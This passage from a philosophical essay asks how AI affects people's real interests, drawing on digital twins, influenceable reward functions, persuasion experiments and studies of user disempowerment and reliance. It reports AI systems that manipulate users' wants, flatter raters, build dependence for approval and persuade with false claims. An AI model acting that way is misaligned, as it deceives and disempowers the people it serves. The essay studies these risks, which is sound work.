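The two-week interval also makes the test easier in one respect, because most participants presumably still had the same jobs, families and neighbours when they answered again. The test does not show whether a model would have foreseen the change in the women's groups of Andhra Pradesh.

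Other researchers have built such models, often called **digital twins**, from surveys alone. *Synthetic Personalities* describes Twin-2K-500, a 2025 dataset for which 2,058 Americans answered hundreds of questions about personality, reasoning and economic preferences over four rounds. Accuracy for individuals was about 0.72, or 0.88 after normalising for how consistently people repeated their own answers, which these figures imply was only about 0.82. The normalised figure is the fairer test of the technology, but the raw one matters more to the person concerned, because an official may act on a wrong prediction about her whether or not she might have contradicted herself.

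Digital twins may also be more alike than the people they represent. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares twins with people on a questionnaire about quantitative and intuitive skills. The twins' average scores were close to the human averages but consistently varied less, perhaps because the language model pulls everyone's answers towards an average of its own. On one scale, the twins' answers also had higher internal consistency than people's (0.87 against 0.75). Such a model might make a carrier who sincerely admires the owner, but practises with his moulds behind his back, seem more typical or consistent than he is.

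*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that predicts how groups, rather than individuals, answer opinion surveys. It uses no interviews or individual training records. On 400 survey results, it scored 84.3 per cent for predicting the direction of differences between groups, against 76.8 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics. On questions held back from training, about 4.5 per cent of its predicted answers would have had to change to match the real distribution.

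A model can correctly predict how many people in a group want something and still be wrong about most of them. Suppose 30 of 100 carriers want training, and the model predicts that 30 do, but they are the wrong 30. Its total is correct, but 60 of its 100 individual predictions are false. A ministry could use the total to decide how many course places to provide, but it would not entitle anyone to tell a particular woman what she really wants.

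### Patients who cannot answer

Doctors already need predictions of this kind when a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia. They usually ask the family what the patient would have wanted, but in studies using hypothetical cases, relatives have guessed wrong about a third of the time. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar people say they want. In 2024 Brian Earp, Rid, Wendler and others proposed a personal version, which would use a language model trained on material such as the patient's own writings.

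The two versions might give different predictions for the believer who thinks that surgery would damn her. A model based on people of her age and sex could well predict that she would consent, because most of them want to live. A model trained on her letters to her pastor would probably predict that she would refuse. The personal model is more useful to the doctors, who want to know what she would choose with her faith intact. Neither prediction would show whether the pastor dominated her when he taught her that faith.

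Researchers can test predictors like these on healthy volunteers by hiding some of their answers from the model. Patients who recover can also say whether the prediction was right, although the illness may have changed their minds.

Predicting what the patient would want is also less presumptuous than predicting what the kiln worker would want, because somebody has to decide about the patient's treatment and she cannot. The kiln worker can speak for herself, so a prediction of what she would want in other circumstances has to be weighed against what she actually says.

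### What nobody can check

A researcher can test a prediction of what the kiln worker will say about training by asking her. He has no such test for a prediction of what she would have wanted if the owner had never had power over her, because he cannot survey people in a world that never existed. A language model can answer both questions equally fluently, but we can infer little about its accuracy on the second from its accuracy on the first.

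Researchers can test some hypothetical questions by making the condition true. Suppose a model predicts that a third of the carriers would ask for training if they learned that the law allows women to fire bricks. A researcher could choose half the carriers at random, have a lawyer explain the law to them, and count how many ask. If the model's predictions were accurate in many such tests at different kilns, there would be some reason to trust its predictions about changes of a similar size. Growing up outside the owner's influence would be a far bigger change, and no experiment on adults can reproduce it.

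Railton noted that we often have a fairly definite idea of how a person's wants would change if she learned one new fact. He suggested that we could work out the effect of a large change in her beliefs by treating it as a series of small ones. But he recognised that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he called "a big 'if'".

### The same facts in two orders

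Suppose the kiln worker has yet to learn two facts about a woman at the next kiln. The woman moulds bricks and earns a third more than the carriers do, and her neighbours have stopped visiting her. At first the worker values skilled work and her own neighbours' company equally, at 5 points each. Whichever she spends a summer on becomes worth 2 points more to her. She expects that she would lose her neighbours' company if she trained.

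If she hears about the pay in spring, she spends the summer practising with a borrowed mould. In autumn she hears about the neighbours and is sorry, but she now values the work at 7 and their company at 5, so she wants training. If she hears about the neighbours in spring, she spends the summer with her own neighbours. By the time she hears about the pay, she values their company at 7 and the work at 5, so she doesn't want training. Either way, she knows both facts by winter, nobody has lied to her, and she has made no mistake in reasoning.

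A defender of full information can object that only one of these women knows what moulding is like, and that a fully informed woman would have had both summers. But the order of the summers could affect what she wants. If the second summer also added 2 points, she would value both options at 7 in either order. If people form later attachments less easily, so that the second summer adds only 1, she would want training by 7 to 6 in one order and reject it by 7 to 6 in the other.

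The commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* thought this problem of order was much harder than some of Sobel's other objections. He also doubted that having lived a life makes someone the right judge of it, since a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was an excellent idea. He preferred to judge people's possible futures by their current values. That seems right in the heroin case, but the owner may have shaped the kiln worker's current values.

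Simulation might help to show how often the order in which real people learn facts affects what they end up wanting. A researcher could present the same facts to a simulated worker in a hundred different orders and see whether she always ended up wanting the same thing. The researcher would still have to check the result against real people, because any difference might come from how the language model processes text rather than from the worker's simulated character.

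### Who chooses the conditions

Suppose a reliable simulation shows that the worker would want training if she had savings, or if she had watched other women mould bricks, but not if her mother moved in with her. That would be more evidence than Lukes ever had. It would show that her present contentment depends partly on her poverty and on never having seen women do this work, and a campaigner could use it to decide what to change first. If she wanted training under almost every condition anyone could think of, the choice of condition would hardly matter.

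When the conditions give different answers, we still face Benton's question of why one of them should define a person's interests. The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who bases a person's good on her wants should correct those wants at all. In a passage that *Against utilitarianism* quotes, he compares correcting wants to looking after a watch. We keep a watch's battery charged because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, we would have no such reason to keep the watch accurate.

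In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) defended the appeal to informed wants. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her unhappy. This is a good reason to add missing facts, but not to remove the kiln owner while keeping the mother, whose influence may be just as strong.

Yudkowsky admitted that programmers would have to choose the starting point for his own procedure, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He hoped the machine would later revise their choice to match what people would want, but different starting points might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard.

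Even with agreed conditions, a model has to learn from what people have said and done, nearly all of it while somebody had power over them. If few owners have offered women training, the records will contain few women who asked for it. A model might then predict that a woman free of the owner's power would not ask for it either. Anyone who relied on that prediction would be treating the effects of his rule as evidence of her real wishes.

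A model might also make the opposite mistake and fill the gaps in an Indian worker's interview with the ambitions of an American graduate. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that data about preferences come mainly from English-speaking, Western and educated people. Such a mistake would give relativists good grounds for their charge of ethnocentrism. Gârbacea recommends modelling individuals instead of an average user. This should reduce the Western bias, but a more accurate model of the worker's current wants would also reproduce any influence the owner has had on them.

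The most useful data would come from women who have left different kilns in different ways. A model could find patterns in far more of this evidence than Lukes could read, but it could not make up for missing interviews. An inspector could treat the model's prediction as a reason to offer the worker training, let her watch women who do the work, and ask her again. If she still said no, he could weigh her refusal against the prediction.

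The owner might get a model of his workers before the inspector does. *Synthetic Personalities* notes that published research lacks digital twins built from the kind of records that companies routinely collect through loyalty schemes and repeat surveys. Companies with such records could use twins to claim to know what people would want without asking them, and to find out which messages would change their minds.

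## Whether a standard holds when AI changes what people want

A company that has worked out which messages would change people's minds can send those messages. If it judges its product by whether users get what they want, it can improve the result either by serving their wants better or by changing their wants into ones that are easier to serve.

### One woman with two sets of wants

Suppose a woman values an evening of piano practice at 6 points and an evening of videos at 4. An app can leave her alone, in which case she practises, or shift her tastes until she values videos at 9 and practice at 2, in which case she watches videos. Which evening is better for her depends on the standard we use.

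| Standard | Left alone, she practises | Shifted, she watches videos | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her present wants | 6 | 4 | Leave her alone |
| Her later wants, once shifted | 2 | 9 | Shift her |
| Her satisfaction at the time | 6 | 9 | Shift her |

If the app leaves her alone, her wants will stay the same, and she will be glad it didn't change them. She will therefore approve of the result either way, and a company that asks its users afterwards whether they are satisfied will hear that they are, whichever course it chose.

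The first two rows of the table compare numbers within a single set of wants. The last row compares a 9 the woman gives with her new wants to a 6 she gives with her old ones, which makes sense only if a point stands for the same amount of satisfaction in both cases. Perhaps the app has only made her give higher scores for the same satisfaction. If each new point is worth half an old one, her 9 is worth 4.5 old points, and satisfaction at the time favours leaving her alone.

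The numbers also don't show whether the app has done anything wrong. If P were drinking alone and V were an evening class, every figure in the table would stay the same, but many people would then approve of the shift.

### Influenceable reward functions

The same thing happens in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a more general mathematical treatment by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024). They found they could make an objectionable influence look desirable by interpreting the same equations differently.

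Researchers often model an AI system as choosing one action after another to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns each action a value. This function normally stays fixed, but Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the system's actions change that state. They call a case normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The piano case is ambiguous in this sense.

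In the researchers' example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. A system that maximises his total satisfaction, as he scores it at the time, will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. The researchers argue that recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, have a similar objective when they learn to maximise clicks over time, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

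Making a system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but not others. A system that plans only one step ahead may still choose clickbait, which gets an immediate click but loses the user's trust later.

Going by people's original wants causes different problems. If a therapy chatbot learns what a patient wants while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, it may keep encouraging them after he would otherwise have begun to question them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his wants, the system will keep him one. Serving original wants can even mean changing a person. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would make him a poet even though he would stay miserable.

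Judging an AI system by what people want later gives it the most freedom to influence them, because what they thought beforehand doesn't count. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings has a similar effect. People rate an answer after reading it, so a chatbot can get high ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

The researchers compared eight objectives, some of which resemble theories of real interests. One measures a system's actions against the wants a person would have had if the system had done nothing. This is close to Lukes's 1974 test and has a similar weakness. An assistant that followed it at the kiln would judge everything by the wants the owner had already given the worker and give no weight to better ones it could help her form. Another objective specifies a single reward function as the correct one, as Yudkowsky's proposal does.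 Somebody then has to defend that choice, just as an objectivist has to defend a list of goods.

The most cautious objective allows the system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by *every* reward function the person could come to have. This rules out the app's shift, which scores 4 by the woman's present wants, while doing nothing scores 6. But it also rules out the evening class for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues concluded that each of the eight objectives either risks bad influence or is too cautious to be practical.

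### Limits on the amount of influence

Some later work limits how much a system may change people instead of deciding which changes are good. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) compares how a person's preferences develop under a system with how they would develop under a baseline. It limits both the total divergence between the two over a period and how far the preferences may move in a single step. If researchers can't observe preferences directly, they can compare the choices people make in a fixed situation.

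A limit of one point a month for each activity would stop the app from changing the woman's tastes in a week, but the app could still raise V from 4 to 9 in five months unless the limit on total divergence prevented it. *Constructive Alignment* focuses especially on changes that leave people worse off, but the limits measure only the size and speed of a change. The women in Andhra Pradesh stopped valuing deference soon after they joined their groups, and an assistant that changed them in the same way might break both limits.

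An assistant can also influence people by keeping their values as they are. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a simulation in which each user has an assistant with a stored model of her values. Her neighbours pull her values towards their average, and the assistant pulls her values back towards the model. The strength of the assistant's pull depends partly on how often she uses it and how susceptible she is.

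The pull is an assumption of the simulation, not a finding about real users, but the danger is plausible. Suppose the kiln worker begins to doubt the rule against training women, but her assistant keeps suggesting jobs like the one she has because she has always said she was content. The assistant doesn't give her any new wants, but it may help preserve an opinion she learned from the owner.

### How much AI changes people's opinions

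In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

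In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by about 14 points more than the non-political chat did. Members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters reached 9.7 after coaching with a tool that let them study the AI that had outperformed them. In the third experiment, professional canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by about 7 pence.

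The AI systems seem to have outperformed the debaters by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and when the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

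This makes it harder to apply Lukes's distinction between accepting reasons and giving way to power. Someone who changes her mind after reading 37 factual claims, roughly the average for an unrestricted AI conversation, seems to have accepted reasons. But if false claims would have persuaded her just as much, the quality of the reasons explains little of the change. Lukes's 2005 view is more useful here because an investigator can check whether the claims are true.

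Most of the effect faded. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about giving.

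A shift of 1.9 points after one short conversation is small but may still matter, since many people talk to AI systems every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. They measured gifts of at most £1 and opinions about public policy, and somebody who changes her mind about a tax may not have changed what she wants from her own life.

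### How AI affects judgement in ordinary use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. People had started these conversations for their own purposes. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentic, or her actions do not fit her values. By authentic values they mean deeper principles that guide a person's judgements across many situations, not shallow preferences. They hold that each person must discover these principles for herself, so an assistant that substitutes its own judgement for hers risks disempowering her, even if the aim is to help. They allow that a person may defer to someone else without losing anything.

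This definition is close to Lukes's idea of living by one's own nature and judgement, but it leaves out a person's circumstances. The researchers say that even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense if he understands his situation and acts from his own values. By that measure, a kiln worker who sees clearly that the owner will never train her, and makes the best of it, isn't disempowered. The study therefore helps explain how an assistant may affect someone's judgement, but it is much less informative about the power that other people hold over them.

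A transcript rarely reveals anyone's deeper values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, they looked for an assistant that confirmed delusions, or a user who kept asking it whether she was a good person. To protect privacy, they had AI models sort and rate the conversations. One model discarded those of little relevance, such as purely technical work, and another rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

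The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

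The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. In 0.018 per cent, they seemed to have acted against their own values. Often they had sent a message the assistant drafted and then regretted it, with "It wasn't me" a typical reaction. The researchers found no such signs of distorted value judgements, the category closest to what Lukes had in mind.

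Sharma and colleagues examined how users felt about such conversations, using a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had judged or acted against their own values, probably because those signs often included regret.

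A company that relied on approval would therefore miss some of the people its product had misled. A method that relies on regret also misses people, because it can identify only those who still hold their old values strongly enough to object. The woman whose app has raised videos to 9 has nothing to regret, and if the shift was complete, her transcript may look like that of any satisfied user. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it could not track how anyone's wants changed from month to month.

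### Taking the system away

A more direct way to find out whether a system has shaped people's wants is to remove it and ask them again. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), they reported that people who left spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. These people knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarised and they reported greater well-being. Once free to return, they used Facebook less than a comparison group and would have accepted less money to give it up again.

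This is an unusually good test of relative autonomy because it removed only one influence. The participants had also lived with and without Facebook, so they came close to meeting Connolly's condition. Their lower demand for Facebook afterwards suggests that part of their earlier attachment depended on using it.

That doesn't mean Facebook had dominated them, because people also lose interest in harmless habits after a break. The trial could include only people willing to leave Facebook for the money offered. It also shows more about how much they wanted Facebook than about what else they wanted from life.

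AI assistants are a harder case, because people use them to form plans and opinions about almost anything. In a 2025 trial, the research organisation METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. The tasks took 19 per cent longer when the programmers could use the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them faster. This suggests that people can misjudge what an assistant does for them, but the trial measured speed, not whether AI had changed what anyone wanted.

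To test wants, a trial would have to ask people about them before they gave up an assistant and at intervals for months afterwards. Suppose the woman with the app gives it up. If after six months she values piano practice and videos equally, at 5 each, the app had evidently been keeping her taste for videos high. If she still rates videos at 9, the taste may have become her own, or the app may have changed her permanently. Withdrawal can't show which, because it detects only influence that needs constant renewal. And even if a want does need renewal, that does not prove that anyone imposed it, as with the faith of French churchgoers.

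### When everyone uses the same few systems

Withdrawal tests one person's dependence on a system, but the system may also influence her through other people. Suppose an app raises her taste for videos by 3 points directly, and by another 2 because her friends use it and talk about what they have watched. If she alone gives it up, her taste falls by 3. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the remaining 2 points had nothing to do with the app. To detect this indirect effect, he would have to persuade her friends to give it up as well.

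Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a related problem in a 2023 study of American college students. Users of TikTok and Instagram wanted payment to leave while other students stayed, but on average they would have paid to have everyone leave, themselves included. They kept using the platforms partly to avoid being the only ones to leave. This is somewhat reassuring for a liberal, because the students could state their wish when asked.

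Switching assistants may not give a person much independence either. Gârbacea argues that developers train models on judgements from a few thousand people and then offer the models to billions. If 60 per cent of those few thousand prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer careful qualifications, a model trained on their averaged preferences will tend to be direct with everyone. Companies may make similar choices about whose judgements to collect, and their assistants would then share some habits.

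That would also weaken the best reply to Benton's objection about third parties. The reply relied on women reaching the same conclusion with help from organisations that agree about little else. If the women, the priest, the union organiser and the official all consult similar AI assistants, the women's agreement is weaker evidence.

Researchers could remove an AI assistant from whole schools or villages instead of from individuals, or compare places that adopted it at different times. They could also record what people want before they first use one. These comparisons become harder as assistants spread, and even people in a village that gives them up will still read and watch things that people elsewhere made with them.

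### Two models that avoid judging wants

Some researchers try to measure what AI does to people's power without deciding what people ought to want. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) considers an AI that can only give advice. People may come to depend on such a system, even though it seems safe because they are free to ignore it. For example, someone who asks it for driving directions may stop checking them, and a year later she may be unable to find the way alone.

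The model tracks reliance, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. Reliance grows when the advisor encourages it and fades with disuse. Suppose a tenth of it fades each week, while the advisor's messages win over a fifth of the behaviour that is still independent:

next week's reliance = 0.9 × this week's reliance + 0.2 × (1 − this week's reliance)

Starting from zero, reliance rises to 0.20, then 0.34, then about 0.44, and eventually levels off at two thirds.

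Oberman defines a person's power as what she can guarantee for herself whatever the advisor says, which he connects with Pettit's account of domination. He proves that relying more on the advisor never increases this power and may reduce it, provided that the advisor can recommend anything she could have done herself. An advisor rewarded for approval has a reason to build reliance if it is patient enough. In one worked example, the advisor's best strategy builds no reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but some in sessions of sixteen. Erasing the advisor's influence often enough removes this incentive, and capping the influence limits how much control she can lose, but neither restores what she has already lost.

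Oberman recognises that a long relationship with an advisor may also change what a person wants, but he leaves this out of his mathematical model. In the model, she loses control with her "goals intact and hands tied". The woman with the app has the opposite problem, since she can still do what she wants but her wants have changed. The model is therefore more useful for detecting dependence than for studying the third dimension of power. It also keeps comparing a person with what she could once do unaided, although Oberman admits that such skills weaken with disuse.

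Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an AI that tries to preserve and increase people's ability to reach a wide range of *possible* goals. The proposal does not use people's actual goals. Heitzig and Potham credit Sen's work on capabilities as their inspiration.

For each possible goal, the AI estimates how likely a person would be to reach it if she had it, giving less weight to goals that take longer to reach. It then combines these estimates into a measure of her power. In the simplest case, someone who could be certain of reaching any one of four goals has a power of 2 bits, and each doubling of the number of goals adds one bit. When the AI combines different people's power, it gives more weight to those who have less.

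At the kiln, an AI with this objective would have a reason to open the training course to women even if none had asked for it. It would not need to know what they would want without the owner's influence. But each goal on its list counts equally, so the ability to paint the gate a new colour could add as much power as the ability to learn skilled work. Someone has to choose which goals to include. The researchers suggest drawing them from what language models have learned about human goals in general, but then what counts as power would depend partly on how those models were trained.

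The app also causes no loss of power by their measure. If the woman can still either practise or watch videos, and is certain to succeed at whichever she chooses, she has 1 bit of power both before and after the shift. An AI could change what everyone wants and still score well, as long as it kept their old options open.

### What each standard could still detect

| Standard | How AI influence affects it | What it could still detect |
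|---|---|---|
| Liberal: stated wants | A system can change the wants that count, and people may approve of the change afterwards | Threats, factual deception, regret, and wishes that people state but cannot fulfil alone, such as for everyone to leave a platform |
| Lukes's 1974 view: choice free of a particular power | Its baseline becomes harder to find when everyone uses similar systems | Wants that fade when a person, or preferably a whole community, stops using the system |
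| Objectivist: goods that do not depend on wants | The standard stays fixed when users' wants change, but AI may influence the people who decide what belongs on the list | Damage to health and loss of opportunities, even among satisfied users |
| Relativist: no standard outside an outlook | A few systems may spread one outlook and leave fewer others from which to criticise it | Outlooks becoming more alike, and conflict between a person's conduct and her own principles, but no independent fact that a change is bad |
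| Lukes's 2005 view: living by one's own nature and judgement | A system can weaken a person's judgement without her noticing, and her "nature" is harder to identify if it has changed her sense of who she is | False claims, growing reliance and decisions handed over to the system, even if she is content |
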